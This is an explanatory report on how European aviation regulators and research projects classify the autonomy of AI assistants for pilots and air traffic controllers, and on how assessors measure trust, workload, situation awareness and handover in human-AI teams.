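# Assessing human performance and safety when pilots and air traffic controllers work with AI assistants

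## AI assistants in aviation and their levels of autonomy

An AI assistant in aviation is an AI-based system that supports a pilot or an air traffic controller by informing, advising or acting. The assistant and its users form a human-AI team, which shares the tasks and goals of an operation. Most assistants that companies have brought to European regulators rely on machine learning, in which engineers train a model on large amounts of data instead of writing out every rule of its behaviour. Assessing such a team means finding out how well the people do their work with the assistant, and whether the operation stays safe when one of them makes a mistake.

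What an assistant does depends on where it works. In the cockpit, for example, PilotEye, a camera-based detector that Daedalean and Avidyne developed together, scans the sky for birds, gliders and parachutes and alerts the pilot to them, according to AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots. In the control tower, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a prototype from the European research project HAIKU, helps controllers order landings and take-offs on the same runway. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) uses it as a test case. For en-route controllers, who handle aircraft between airports, the *Automation roadmap* from SESAR JU (SESAR is the European research programme for air traffic management) lists trajectory prediction tools. These predict where each aircraft will be some minutes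 ahead, which helps to detect and resolve conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to come too close) early.

### Who decides, who acts and who can override

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI applications into AI levels, from 1A to 3B, by how much authority they hold. Its Concept Paper Issue 02 of March 2024 defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing approval from the other member of the team. The levels build on a 2000 model by Parasuraman and colleagues, who divided the work a machine can take over into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and carrying out the decision.

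At Level 1A, the assistant only improves the information the user sees, for instance by sorting it or predicting how it will develop. The human decides and acts, and can disregard what the assistant shows. Hughes reported in 2023 that PilotEye belongs to Level 1.

Level 1B adds support for choosing between courses of action. A choice between two options qualifies, such as when the assistant suggests a radio frequency and the pilot accepts or amends it. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that would fit this level. It helps a crew compare options and spot uncertainty, and its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, insists that the pilot remains the one who decides. EASA assigns the chosen action to the user alone, but adds in a note that a Level 1 assistant may carry out some actions automatically without changing its class. The classification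 depends on who makes the decision, which at Level 1 is always the human.

From level 2A, the assistant can carry out decisions and sometimes make them. A pilot may decide to prepare for landing and let the assistant configure the aircraft. At the height where a crew must either land or climb away, the assistant may decide to continue with an automatic landing, but the pilot can still go around. EASA calls this arrangement "directed", meaning that the human can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action, and so keeps full authority.

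At level 2B, the human supervises and holds partial authority. The assistant makes some decisions and carries them out fairly independently, but the human can intervene in every action. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew. The pilot and virtual co-pilot talk in ordinary language, maintain a shared understanding of the situation and redistribute tasks during the flight. The boundary of this level is the hardest to draw in practice, because assistants on both sides of it can decide and act.

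At level 3A, the system makes and carries out the decisions while a human oversees it. After an alert, the human can override selected decisions when safety or security requires it. For example, an operator may supervise a fleet of drones and end the flight of one of them when an alarm sounds. At level 3B, no human takes part in the operation, so no one can override the system's decisions.

Under EASA's rules, an assistant takes the highest level that any of its capabilities reaches, and a developer in doubt should assume the higher level. A system that spends nearly all its time displaying information, but can also carry out a manoeuvre it has chosen itself, is therefore at least level 2A. The developer must also consider the user's whole task, because dividing the system into small internal functions could lead to a level that has little to do with what the user oversees.

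### The SESAR levels

SESAR has its own scale, from 0 to 5, which covers automation with or without AI. Stroeve and colleagues align it with EASA's levels as follows. The names of the human roles come from SESAR JU, which gives them for levels 1 to 4.

| SESAR level | EASA level | The human's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0, low automation | 1A | Takes all decisions and implements them, with or without help in execution |
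| 1, decision support | 1B | "Enhanced decision-maker": chooses among the options on offer |
| 2, resolution support | 2A | "Director": approves, improves or replaces the proposed solution, which the system then implements |
| 3, conditional automation | 2B | "Supervisor": decides what to hand to the system and overrides it where necessary |
| 4, confined automation | 3A | "Safeguarder": steps in when the system asks |
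| 5, full automation | 3B | None |

The SESAR and EASA scales match well but not exactly. A SESAR "director" judges a solution before the system implements it, whereas EASA's level 2A also includes an automatic landing that goes ahead unless the pilot objects. For a busy person, approving a proposal and stopping an action already under way are different tasks. A SESAR level can change during operations: when a level 4 system detects that it is about to leave the conditions it can handle, it suggests a return to level 3 or lower. By contrast, an EASA level is fixed for the life of the design and describes the most an assistant can do, not what it is doing at a particular moment.

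SESAR JU expects European air traffic management to work at level 0 by 2030, at level 2 by 2035 and, for certain phases of flight, at level 4 by 2045. It also notes that simple tasks can reach high levels of automation without AI.

EASA has recently added a Level 0 below its other three levels, which could be confused with SESAR's level 0. EASA (2026) lists it in a paper for the September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, published by the United Nations' aviation agency ICAO. EASA's Level 0 covers AI that gathers and analyses information with no direct interaction with an end user and no link to a decision. SESAR's level 0 has a human user at its centre and corresponds to EASA's level 1A.

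### Human performance and its main concepts

Human performance is how well pilots and controllers do their part of the work, including how reliably they catch errors. For example, a pilot repeats a controller's instruction over the radio, which is called a readback. If the pilot repeats the wrong altitude and the controller doesn't notice, two aircraft may end up at the same altitude. At a trade fair in 2026, the electronics company Rohde & Schwarz showed a speech recognition system meant to flag such mismatches as they occur, according to ETN's *Tekoäly alkaa tulkita lentäjän ja lennonjohdon välistä radioliikennettä* (2026).

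Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what comes next. A pilot on final approach may read the speed correctly and know that the runway is wet, yet fail to foresee that the aircraft will run off the far end. Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft maker, sells an alerting system for this situation. According to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026), the system uses speed, weight, flap setting, braking capacity and runway condition to continually recalculate whether enough distance remains to stop. It alerts the crew, who decide whether to go around.

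Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to the person's capacity, so the same traffic can overload a tired controller but not a rested one. Embraer's automatic take-off system raises the aircraft's nose and flies the first part of the climb. The crew watch it closely, ready to take over, and can give more attention to the aircraft's systems and the surrounding airspace, according to New Atlas' *World's first commercial airliner cleared for fully autonomous takeoff*. Their total workload may not fall, however, because monitoring the system also takes effort.

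Calibrated trust matches how reliable the assistant is in the current situation. Reliability depends on the situation because every assistant has an operational design domain, meaning the conditions its makers designed it for. A pilot with well-calibrated trust might rely on a camera-based traffic detector in clear daylight and search the sky harder in haze. EASA warns about both over-trust and under-trust. Better assistants may make trust harder to calibrate. Stroeve and colleagues cite the human factors researcher Endsley, who lists as one of the "ironies of AI" that people become less able to judge an AI's trustworthiness as it communicates more naturally.

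Overreliance is following the assistant, or not checking it, when it is wrong. For example, a tower controller might accept a proposed landing order without noticing that it leaves too little room behind a heavy jet. Overreliance is a behavior, so it can occur even when trust, which is an attitude, is low. A controller may seriously doubt a proposal and follow it anyway because there is no time to work out another.

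### Why safety belongs to the whole operation

An operation can go wrong even when the tower's sequencing assistant always proposes a workable order and all the equipment works as designed. For example, a crew may take longer than usual to leave the runway, the proposal on the screen may change while the controller is looking out of the window, and the controller may then clear the next aircraft based on the old proposal.

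Stroeve and colleagues write that safety is not an intrinsic property of an AI-based system. The effect of an AI component on safety depends on how it interacts with other equipment, with people who follow procedures, and with conditions such as weather and traffic. Together, these make up the sociotechnical system. Older methods of safety assessment are poorly suited to such systems. Fault trees, for example, trace an accident back to combinations of failures, and engineers devised them for physical parts whose failures they can count. Stroeve and colleagues see limits in these methods for any software and for human behaviour. They expect machine learning, and the shift of tasks from people to AI, to make those limits more serious.

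Conversely, an operation can be safe even if one of its components is imperfect. AOPA notes that PilotEye works alongside existing traffic-avoidance systems, so a glider that the cameras miss may still show up on another device or be seen by the pilot. That safety margin shrinks if pilots look outside less because they have the detector, and testing the detector alone would not reveal this change.

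European law on air traffic management defines a functional system as a combination of procedures, people and equipment, so an assessment of a new controller tool has to include the controllers. Aircraft engineers define a system more narrowly, as a set of inter-related items arranged to perform a function, which leaves out the pilot. EASA closes part of this gap by asking every developer for a concept of operations, which describes the users, their tasks, how they divide work with the AI, and the conditions of use, including situations in which the AI performs badly.

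Testing the component is still necessary. A model may give poor answers on data unlike anything in its training, and EASA wants developers to build in monitoring that detects this. But when the whole system is outside the conditions it was designed for, EASA expects alerts and procedures to keep the operation safe. Both depend on a person who notices the alert and knows what to do, and EASA wrote in its 2026 paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

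### The state of the rules and of actual use

So far EASA has steered AI mainly through guidance. Issue 02 sets objectives for Levels 1 and 2, and applies only to models that stop learning before approval. EASA does not regard it as definitive. However, EASA reported in its AI Roadmap 2.0 of May 2023 that it was already applying its first concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular design. Issue 02 also excludes machine learning from the most critical functions for now. For the best-understood techniques, those that learn from labelled examples, EASA will at first refuse applications whose AI components need either of the two highest software assurance levels in aircraft or in air traffic management.

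The first formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. It responds to the European Union's AI Act, the general law that sets requirements for high-risk AI, and contains specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal will adapt these general specifications to individual aviation domains, and was planned for 2026 according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA intends to amend several regulations, including those on aircrew, controller licences and air traffic management. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. As of 10 September, according to Ryan, EASA had not yet replied to them or published the second proposal.

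Meanwhile, the guidance has moved ahead of the rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. EASA still described it as a proposed issue in September and does not appear to have published a final version by the end of November.

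The United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is also still writing its guidance. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the FAA and EASA as adapting existing safety standards to AI, with an emphasis on validating models and monitoring them continuously. The two agencies already work together on individual products. By June 2025, delegations from both had completed two of the four audits for PilotEye, and AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reported that certification was expected at the end of that year. The date then slipped. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. There is no public sign that either agency has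 issued a certificate.

Some cockpit systems certified in 2026 are highly autonomous but apparently do not use AI. In August, three authorities, including the FAA and EASA, certified a light jet with Garmin Emergency Autoland, which can choose an airport, inform air traffic control and land without pilot input (AVweb, *Phenom 300EV Earns Triple Certification*). At the end of November, Brazil's authority certified Embraer's automatic take-off system, which AVweb's *Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification* calls "software-based". Neither report mentions machine learning, and EASA assigns AI levels only to systems that contain it. EASA also approved Embraer's runway-overrun alert in July. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* had named such alerting as a likely first use of certified AI, but Le Journal de l'Aviation mentions only algorithms, which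 need not involve machine learning.

Stroeve and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no AI-based system with a medium level of automation was active in aviation operations, and nothing public since then contradicts them. They also place all AI for cockpits and control rooms at technology readiness levels 1 to 6 on a nine-level scale, where level 6 means a prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment. That rating seems slightly too low for PilotEye, which was halfway through its certification audits a year earlier. It is more accurate for assistants that share decisions with their users. Evidence about those assistants has to come from prototypes and experiments, since only conventional automation has long service records.

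## The human, AI and system factors and how they structure an assessment

Assessors need to decide what to examine before they test a prototype assistant, so they start from a list of factors. These are properties of the human, the AI or the surrounding system that affect performance or safety. Otherwise, a simulator session can produce a lot of data from radio recordings, eye tracking and questionnaires and still not show who would take over if the assistant stopped working.

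Three existing sources together cover the human, AI and system factors, although no aviation body appears to have published a list under exactly those headings. The most detailed is *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025), which sets out 165 requirements, grouped into eight areas and phrased as questions that a design team must answer with evidence. EASA's guidance shares 51 of them. Barry Kirwan works at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, and also co-wrote the framework by Stroeve and colleagues. He wrote the requirements for the HAIKU project after reviewing seventy years of research on how people work with machines, along with SESAR's and EASA's guidance and the EU's AI Act. He concedes that his choice of themes, which draws on his four decades in aviation, nuclear power and petrochemicals, is somewhat subjective.

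| Kirwan's area | What it covers | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | Involving pilots and controllers at every stage | 5 |
| Roles and responsibilities | Autonomy, division of tasks, human oversight | 30 |
| Sense-making | Shared situation awareness, trustworthy information, explainability, abnormal events | 44 |
| Communication | Dialogue, speech and gestures | 21 |
| Teamworking | How people and AI work as a team | 11 |
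| Errors and failure management | Noticing AI errors and recovering from them | 13 |
| Competencies and training | New skills, new training needs | 18 |
| Organisational readiness | Staffing, user acceptance, ethics and well-being | 25 |

The counts add up to 167, two more than the total Kirwan gives.

Kirwan also ties the areas to stages of design. While a concept is on paper, at technology readiness levels 1 and 2, the team mainly settles who is in charge. It considers sense-making and communication when it has the first prototypes, at levels 3 and 4. At levels 5 and 6, it runs realistic simulations with pilots or controllers and studies errors and failures. Training and well-being can usually wait until level 7, but Kirwan advises looking at staffing early because it can be a "deal-breaker".

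The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, set out a research agenda for the Air Force in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). Stroeve and colleagues list its topics as models of the human-AI team, team processes and interaction, situation awareness, transparency and explainability, trust, decision bias and training. The report, which deals with military tasks, also covers characteristics of the team itself, such as who belongs to it and how far its members' goals depend on one another.

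*Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), from the European research project SafeTeam, is a measurement guide for people without training in human factors. It divides measures into three groups, covering the quality of the cooperation, the user's attitude to the assistant and the user's mental state.

The three lists differ in what they include. Kirwan includes staffing, pay and union concerns, which are not among SafeTeam's dimensions. SafeTeam includes mind-wandering and the sense of agency (the feeling of causing what happens), neither of which is a heading in Kirwan's set. The National Academies treat decision bias as a separate topic, whereas SafeTeam covers it under complacency. Fatigue is not a heading in any of the three. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (Midwood, 2026) proposes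 making the pilot's changing physical and mental state an explicit part of the system, but its argument is based on fighter aviation and it reports no trial.

There is also disagreement about whether to call the AI a team member. Kirwan devotes an area to teamworking, but he agrees with the FAA that nobody should present an AI as a person. He cites a study in which people performed better when they knew their partner was an AI than when researchers presented it as human. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* uses "team" to describe the process of working together and states that the word does not imply human-like agency. For an assessment, a written record of who makes which decisions matters more than the label.

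### The human

Workload may become more uneven with AI. Kirwan expects longer quiet periods, followed by intense ones if the assistant suddenly stops working. Workload is on SafeTeam's list, and assessors measure it with user ratings or bodily signals such as heart rate. They need separate figures for quiet and busy periods, because an average would hide the difference.

Situation awareness appears on all three lists. Kirwan places it inside sense-making because a controller needs to know both that the assistant predicts a conflict and why. Assessors usually measure it by asking users about the traffic and checking their answers against the simulator. It is less clear how much of it a person needs. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) suggests that the human may not need much with the most autonomous unmanned vehicles. That may hold if nobody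 has to rescue the vehicle, but at level 2B the controller has to stay aware enough to step in.

SafeTeam and the National Academies list trust explicitly, while Kirwan addresses many of the same issues under trustworthy information. Assessors can tell whether trust is calibrated by comparing how often users follow the assistant with how often it is right, separately for easy and difficult conditions.

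Skill here means what users can still do without the assistant, and it belongs to Kirwan's area of competencies. It can be tested by taking the assistant away at the start and again after months of use, but a typical trial is too short for that. Kirwan calls for simulations that last months instead of days or weeks. He also points out that future pilots who have always worked with AI will have no earlier experience to compare its advice with.

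Fatigue and startle both reduce what a person can do at a given moment. Fatigue builds up slowly, and assessors can track it with ratings or with electrodes that record brain activity. Startle follows a sudden event such as a lightning strike and disrupts thinking for around 20 seconds. HAIKU's cockpit assistant FOCUS detects startle from breathing, heart rate and skin conductance. It then compares where the pilot is looking with where the emergency procedure requires them to look.

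Acceptance of the role is whether pilots and controllers are willing to do the job that the assistant leaves them. Kirwan lists nine requirements on user acceptance, and SafeTeam connects acceptance to the sense of control. Assessors can ask pilots and controllers about it in interviews, or record how often they choose to switch the assistant on. People may not accept an assistant even if they perform better with it. SafeTeam cites a 2007 study in which drivers preferred collision warnings to automatic control, even though they did better with automatic control.

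### The AI

Reliability is the share of cases in which the assistant's output is good enough to use. Kirwan takes this factor from Parasuraman, who found that reliability was one of the main factors in whether people use automation well, rely on it too much or abandon it. Developers can measure it on recorded or simulated traffic. They need separate figures for conditions inside and outside the operational design domain, because outside it the best output may be no proposal.

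Two assistants that are each wrong once in a hundred cases can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. One may propose an altitude that any controller would see is wrong, while the other proposes a plausible one that leads to a conflict four minutes later. Assessors therefore need to measure the type of error separately, sorting errors by their consequences and by how often users notice them. This belongs to Kirwan's area of errors and failure management. He writes that designers know the general kinds of error, such as those caused by biased data or by rare cases at the edge of the training data, but have no model of when each is likely.

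Explainability is on all three lists. Kirwan distinguishes an explanation that a crew can use during a flight from one that lets an engineer trace an output back to data and algorithms. For example, HAIKU's diversion assistant, COMBI, finds up to three alternative airports in less than a minute, and the crew can query its choice by criteria such as fuel or runway. SafeTeam measures how satisfied users are with explanations. Assessors could also ask users to repeat the reason in their own words, since a satisfying explanation may still mislead them. Kirwan warns that explanations of AI are approximations and recommends giving pilots a display of the main safety information that has not passed through the AI.

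Stated confidence is the assistant's estimate of how likely it is to be right. Kirwan wants users to consider it alongside how closely the current situation resembles the training data. In principle, a simple check is whether about 90 percent of the proposals the assistant marks as 90 percent certain turn out to be right.

Predictability is how well users can foresee what the assistant will do. Kirwan takes it from a published taxonomy of human-AI collaboration. SafeTeam links a lack of predictability to "automation surprises", in which pilots wonder what the system is doing and why. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* similarly links a shared understanding of the task to the ability to anticipate a partner's actions. SafeTeam's predictability questionnaire has six statements, which users rate after each trial. An assessor can also pause the simulation and ask users what the assistant will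 do next.

Timing is when an output arrives relative to when the user needs it. None of the three lists has a heading for it, although Kirwan mentions that an assistant should adapt to the team's tempo. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) focuses on time and derives guidelines for planning the joint work of people and software. System logs record timing to a fraction of a second, but only the users can tell whether it suited them.

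### The surrounding system

Much of Kirwan's second-largest area concerns the allocation of authority. An assessor can read the procedures to see who has authority to decide, then check the logs to see who actually decided. These may differ, since a controller with full authority but only three seconds to use it will mostly let the assistant decide. In air traffic management, many organisations contribute to a decision, but one supervisor or controller typically makes the final decision, according to *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*.

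The interface is the displays, sounds and controls through which the user and the assistant exchange information. Kirwan covers it under both sense-making and communication. Experts can walk through tasks on an early mock-up. Later, users can rate the interface on a usability scale while observers count their errors. Small details of the interface matter. For example, when FOCUS's designers went through Kirwan's requirements, one result was a change to how the display shows whether the assistant is on or off.

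Time available is the time between a problem becoming visible and the last moment someone can solve it. It is a property of the traffic and the airspace, and Neerincx and colleagues' concern with time relates to it most directly. SafeTeam's measure of response time means little without it, because a ten-second response that is fine with two minutes available is dangerous with twelve seconds.

Handover procedures determine how tasks pass between the user and the assistant. Kirwan covers them under abnormal events and degraded modes. SafeTeam describes the difficulty of taking over as being "out of the loop", meaning that people who have only been monitoring take longer to work out what has failed, whether to intervene and how. Assessors measure a handover by switching the assistant off mid-scenario and timing how long the user takes to regain control of the situation.

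Other safety barriers, such as conflict alerts and the second pilot, can catch what the team misses. Kirwan draws on the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens only when holes in several layers of defence line up, and warns that AI could make the layers less independent. For example, if a sequencing assistant and a conflict alert rely on the same wrong prediction, both will fail at once. Engineers can look for this by tracing which data and software the barriers share.

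Training is on both Kirwan's list and the National Academies' list. The pilots and controllers in HAIKU's simulations said they would want special training to work with the assistants. An assessor can test whether a course helps by giving trained and untrained users the same faulty proposals and comparing their responses.

Responsibility and safety culture are the hardest factors to measure in a simulator. Kirwan describes a double bind in which a court, after an accident, might ask a controller why she followed bad advice from the AI, or why she ignored good advice. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* identifies the diffusion of responsibility as a separate risk. Safety culture is the priority an organisation gives to safety, and more than 30 European air traffic management organisations have surveyed theirs. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation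 Safety Culture* lists the eight dimensions these surveys measure, including management commitment, reporting without fear of blame, and staff and equipment. Repeating a survey after an assistant enters service could show whether staff have begun to leave safety to the AI, which is Kirwan's main concern.

### How the factors affect one another

The human, AI and system factors usually affect one another. Suppose a controller has 40 seconds to decide on a proposal and the assistant's explanation takes 15 seconds to appear. If she waits for it, she has to keep the proposal in mind while dealing with other aircraft, which raises her workload. Whether she waits or decides without the explanation, she is less likely to notice an error. Assessors can test this effect by delaying the explanation in some runs and keeping everything else the same.

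A system's reliability affects how much people trust it, and their trust affects how closely they check it. SafeTeam summarises research showing that people who place high trust in an imperfect system tend to stop monitoring the raw information behind it, and so miss its failures. This is more likely when the system rarely fails, because users may never have seen it go wrong. People who trust a useful system too little leave it unused, which can also happen when the system is opaque.

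Lower workload is not always an improvement either. SafeTeam describes an experiment by Casner and Schooler, who had pilots fly simulated approaches and asked them at set moments what they were thinking about. With more automation and nothing to do, the pilots spent more of their time on thoughts unrelated to the flight, when they could have been planning ahead. *Using System-dynamic Models for investigating Human-AI Teaming in the Flight Deck*, which describes the HARMONY research project, likewise lists reduced workload as a possible cause of poorer situation awareness. It adds that, more slowly, weak explanations or training can erode trust, and misplaced reliance can erode skill over the years.

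Better explanations do not necessarily help people catch errors. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) reports an experiment in which novices worked with an AI that suggested trajectories. Ensuring that they understood how good a suggestion was did not significantly improve their performance or the awareness they shared with the AI. In a second phase, some participants had to interact with the figures behind the suggestion while others only looked at it. Those who interacted had more accurate shared awareness and performed better, though they enjoyed the work less. The result suggests that performance depends on whether people actively process the information. It may not fully apply to controllers, because the researchers made all the AI's errors risky and easy enough for novices to detect.

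One poor factor can also be harmless if the others make up for it, so separate pass marks for each factor cannot capture their combined effect. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* uses the idea of a "human performance envelope", the range of combinations of factors that keep a controller's performance acceptable. A controller with a very high workload may stay inside the envelope if she is rested and knows the traffic well, but the same workload may push her out of it on a night shift with an unfamiliar assistant.

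### Measuring instruments and their weaknesses

A good measure of a factor changes when that factor changes but not when something else does. SafeTeam calls these properties sensitivity and selectivity. It also lists criteria that matter in a cockpit or control room, including that the measure should not disturb the work and that users should accept it. No single instrument meets all the criteria, so SafeTeam recommends combining several.

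The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is the best-known questionnaire for workload. After a task, users rate its mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, their effort and their frustration. In the full version, they also compare the six scales in pairs to show which mattered most, and the assessor uses these comparisons to weight the ratings. The questionnaire needs only a form and a few minutes. But people answer from memory, may give the answers they think are expected, and differ in how they use the scales. A single rating at the end also gives little information about when workload was high, and asking more often interrupts the work.

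The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what people know about the situation rather than asking them to rate their own awareness. The assessor freezes the simulation at an unannounced moment, blanks the screens and asks questions such as which aircraft are descending and which two will come closest in the next five minutes. The simulator supplies the correct answers. The freeze is also the method's weakness because it interrupts the work, cannot be used with live traffic, and may lead participants to memorise details for the next round of questions. A controller who knows where to find an altitude on her screen may fail to recall it and get a low score. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* found that all such methods have limitations, but that researchers and practitioners have not abandoned any of them.

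Trust scales measure how far users agree with statements such as "I can rely on the system". Assessors measure observed reliance from logs of which proposals users accepted, changed or rejected. They cannot tell from these logs alone whether a user checked a proposal before accepting it, so they have to plant wrong proposals among the sound ones.

Signal detection theory, which SafeTeam mentions as an extension of simple error rates, helps interpret the results. Suppose a controller sees 200 proposals, of which 20 are wrong. She rejects 12 of the wrong ones, a hit rate *H* of 0.60, and 9 of the 180 sound ones, a false-alarm rate *F* of 0.05. Her ability to tell wrong proposals from sound ones is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and her bias is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here *d′* is about 1.9 and *c* is about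 0.7, and a positive *c* means she leans towards accepting proposals.

After a warning about the assistant, she rejects 16 of the wrong proposals and 27 of the sound ones. She now catches more errors, but *d′* is still about 1.9 and only *c* has changed, to about 0.1. The warning has made her more willing to reject proposals but no better at telling wrong ones from sound ones. A drawback of such tests is that, with one proposal in ten wrong, participants soon expect errors and probably check more than they would at work.

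An assistant's effect can vary so much between situations that an average is misleading. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases, with and without an AI warning tool. The tool made people slightly better in some situations and much worse in others. Assessors in aviation should report results separately for right and wrong advice.

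Physiological signals have the advantage of being continuous. Eye trackers record where users look, electrodes pick up brain activity, and other sensors measure heart rate, breathing or sweating. But the signals are hard to interpret. SafeTeam notes that a rise in arousal can mean stress, engagement or surprise. An eye tracker can show that a pilot looked at the altitude but not that she took it in. The equipment also needs calibration and may get in the way. Kirwan adds that pilots may object to the recordings, because these could raise doubts about their medical fitness to fly.

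### From a factor to a testable claim

A requirement such as "the controller should have calibrated trust" is too vague to test. To make it testable, an assessor names the factor, its link to an outcome, an observable indicator, and a criterion for passing. For trust, the link might be that a controller who accepts a flawed clearance without checking it can bring two aircraft too close together. The indicator is then the share of flawed clearances that the controller rejects, and the criterion is the minimum acceptable share.

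In an invented example, an assistant proposes descent clearances to an en-route controller. At level 1B, it offers two possible descents, and she chooses one, changes it or ignores both, then gives the instruction by radio. At level 2B, the assistant itself sends clearances to the cockpit over a data link, and she supervises and can cancel any of them. In both versions, the assessors plant 20 flawed clearances that overlook a climbing aircraft. The criteria in the table are also invented.

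| Factor | Link to the outcome | Indicator and criterion at level 1B | Indicator and criterion at level 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust | Unchecked errors lead to conflicts | Rejects at least 19 of 20 flawed proposals and uses at least 9 in 10 sound ones | Cancels at least 19 of 20 flawed clearances before the aircraft descends and leaves at least 9 in 10 sound ones alone |
| Explainability and timing | Late reasons leave no time to check | Reason appears together with the proposal | Reason appears at least 20 seconds before the clearance goes out |
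| Situation awareness | A controller who has lost track cannot solve a conflict | SAGAT score for traffic no lower than without the assistant | Same, and 9 in 10 answers correct about clearances already sent |
| Workload | Overload delays other instructions | NASA-TLX no higher than without the assistant | Same, with a separate rating for the five minutes after a failure |
| Handover | After a failure she must separate the traffic alone | Gives the next descent without help and on time | Takes over all descents within one minute and keeps all aircraft separated |

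The most important difference is what happens if the controller does nothing. At level 1B the aircraft stays at its altitude, which may waste time and fuel but rarely creates a conflict. At level 2B the flawed clearance takes effect, so the same lapse of attention is more dangerous and the assessment has to give more weight to whether she notices the flaw in time.

The criteria are the weakest part of such a claim because there are no generally accepted pass marks for calibrated trust or shared situation awareness. Comparison with today's operation is a reasonable starting point. Small trials also leave much uncertainty about error rates. Even if the controller catches all 20 flawed clearances, her true miss rate could be almost 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, assuming the cases are independent. For rare but serious errors, assessors need more data or a model of the whole operation.

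An assessment also has to combine claims from different fields into one judgement. Stroeve and colleagues treat human factors as one of ten key performance areas and grade each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. This grading is part of a seven-step cycle in which the results go back to the designers.

### Coverage without weights

A list of factors helps assessors avoid omissions but does not show which factor matters most, and the number of requirements under each factor is a poor guide. In Kirwan's set, teamworking has only 11 requirements, a quarter as many as sense-making, yet he calls it possibly the area in most urgent need of research. A design that meets 160 requirements could still be unsafe because it fails one other.

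A list of factors also does not explain how they work together. The HARMONY researchers object that much of the existing literature is descriptive, identifying trust, workload and transparency as key variables but rarely capturing how they influence one another over time. Research outside aviation supports this objection. *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance* (Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler, 2025) reviewed empirical studies of AI from 2018 to 2024, found 24 factors that affect joint performance, and connected them in a graph of dependencies. It concluded that the effects are often non-linear, so a small change in one factor can have a large effect on the result, or none.

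SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) begins by modelling the key factors and their interactions, before design and assessment. HARMONY plans to go further by building a computer simulation of how trust, workload, explainability, performance and situation awareness develop together, and checking it against trained pilots in flight simulators. So far it has announced a first diagram of causes and effects, centred on trust. Measures for the team as a whole are also at an early stage. The National Academies judged in 2022 that methods for evaluating a human-AI team's resilience still needed validation, and NASA's *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation* calls for research into the overall performance of such teams.

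People who use the lists reply that they need them well before anyone can build a reliable causal model. Early in a project, a team may have no working prototype to simulate but is already making decisions that will be expensive to reverse. Each design team took about a day to go through Kirwan's requirements and could mark questions as "not applicable" or leave them for later. The team behind the startle assistant identified 27 issues to consider or test in its next simulation, including workload measures and possible interference with other cockpit alerts. According to Kirwan, the teams found the exercise useful and even provocative.

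That is a good argument for using a list to find problems, and weights would differ between a single-pilot cockpit and a control tower anyway. It is a weaker argument for using a list to decide whether a design is safe. The evidence comes from the project that produced the requirements, and Kirwan reports no comparison with a team that worked without them.

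## Why more autonomy changes the human's task

How much each factor matters depends on what the assistant leaves the person to do. A controller who picks one of two proposed descents has to know the traffic, and choosing keeps that knowledge current. If the assistant sends the descents itself, she still needs that knowledge in case something goes wrong, but has less reason to build it. Automation theorists, who have worked on this problem since the 1980s, predict that as a system takes over more of the work, routine performance improves but recovery from failure gets worse.

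### Stages and levels of automation

The 2000 model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which underlies EASA's levels, lets a designer set the amount of automation separately for each of four stages, from gathering information to acting. For example, a conflict detection tool may do nearly all the analysis while the controller still makes every decision and gives every instruction. For decisions, the model uses a ten-point scale that dates back to Sheridan and Verplank's work in 1978. At point 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, whereas at point 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

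The designer judges each setting mainly by its effect on the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. These criteria favour automating information tasks extensively and being more cautious about automating high-risk decisions. The National Academies gave similar advice for AI in 2022. They expected the most benefit from AI that helps people understand events, and the most trouble from AI that performs a whole function, from collecting data to acting on it.

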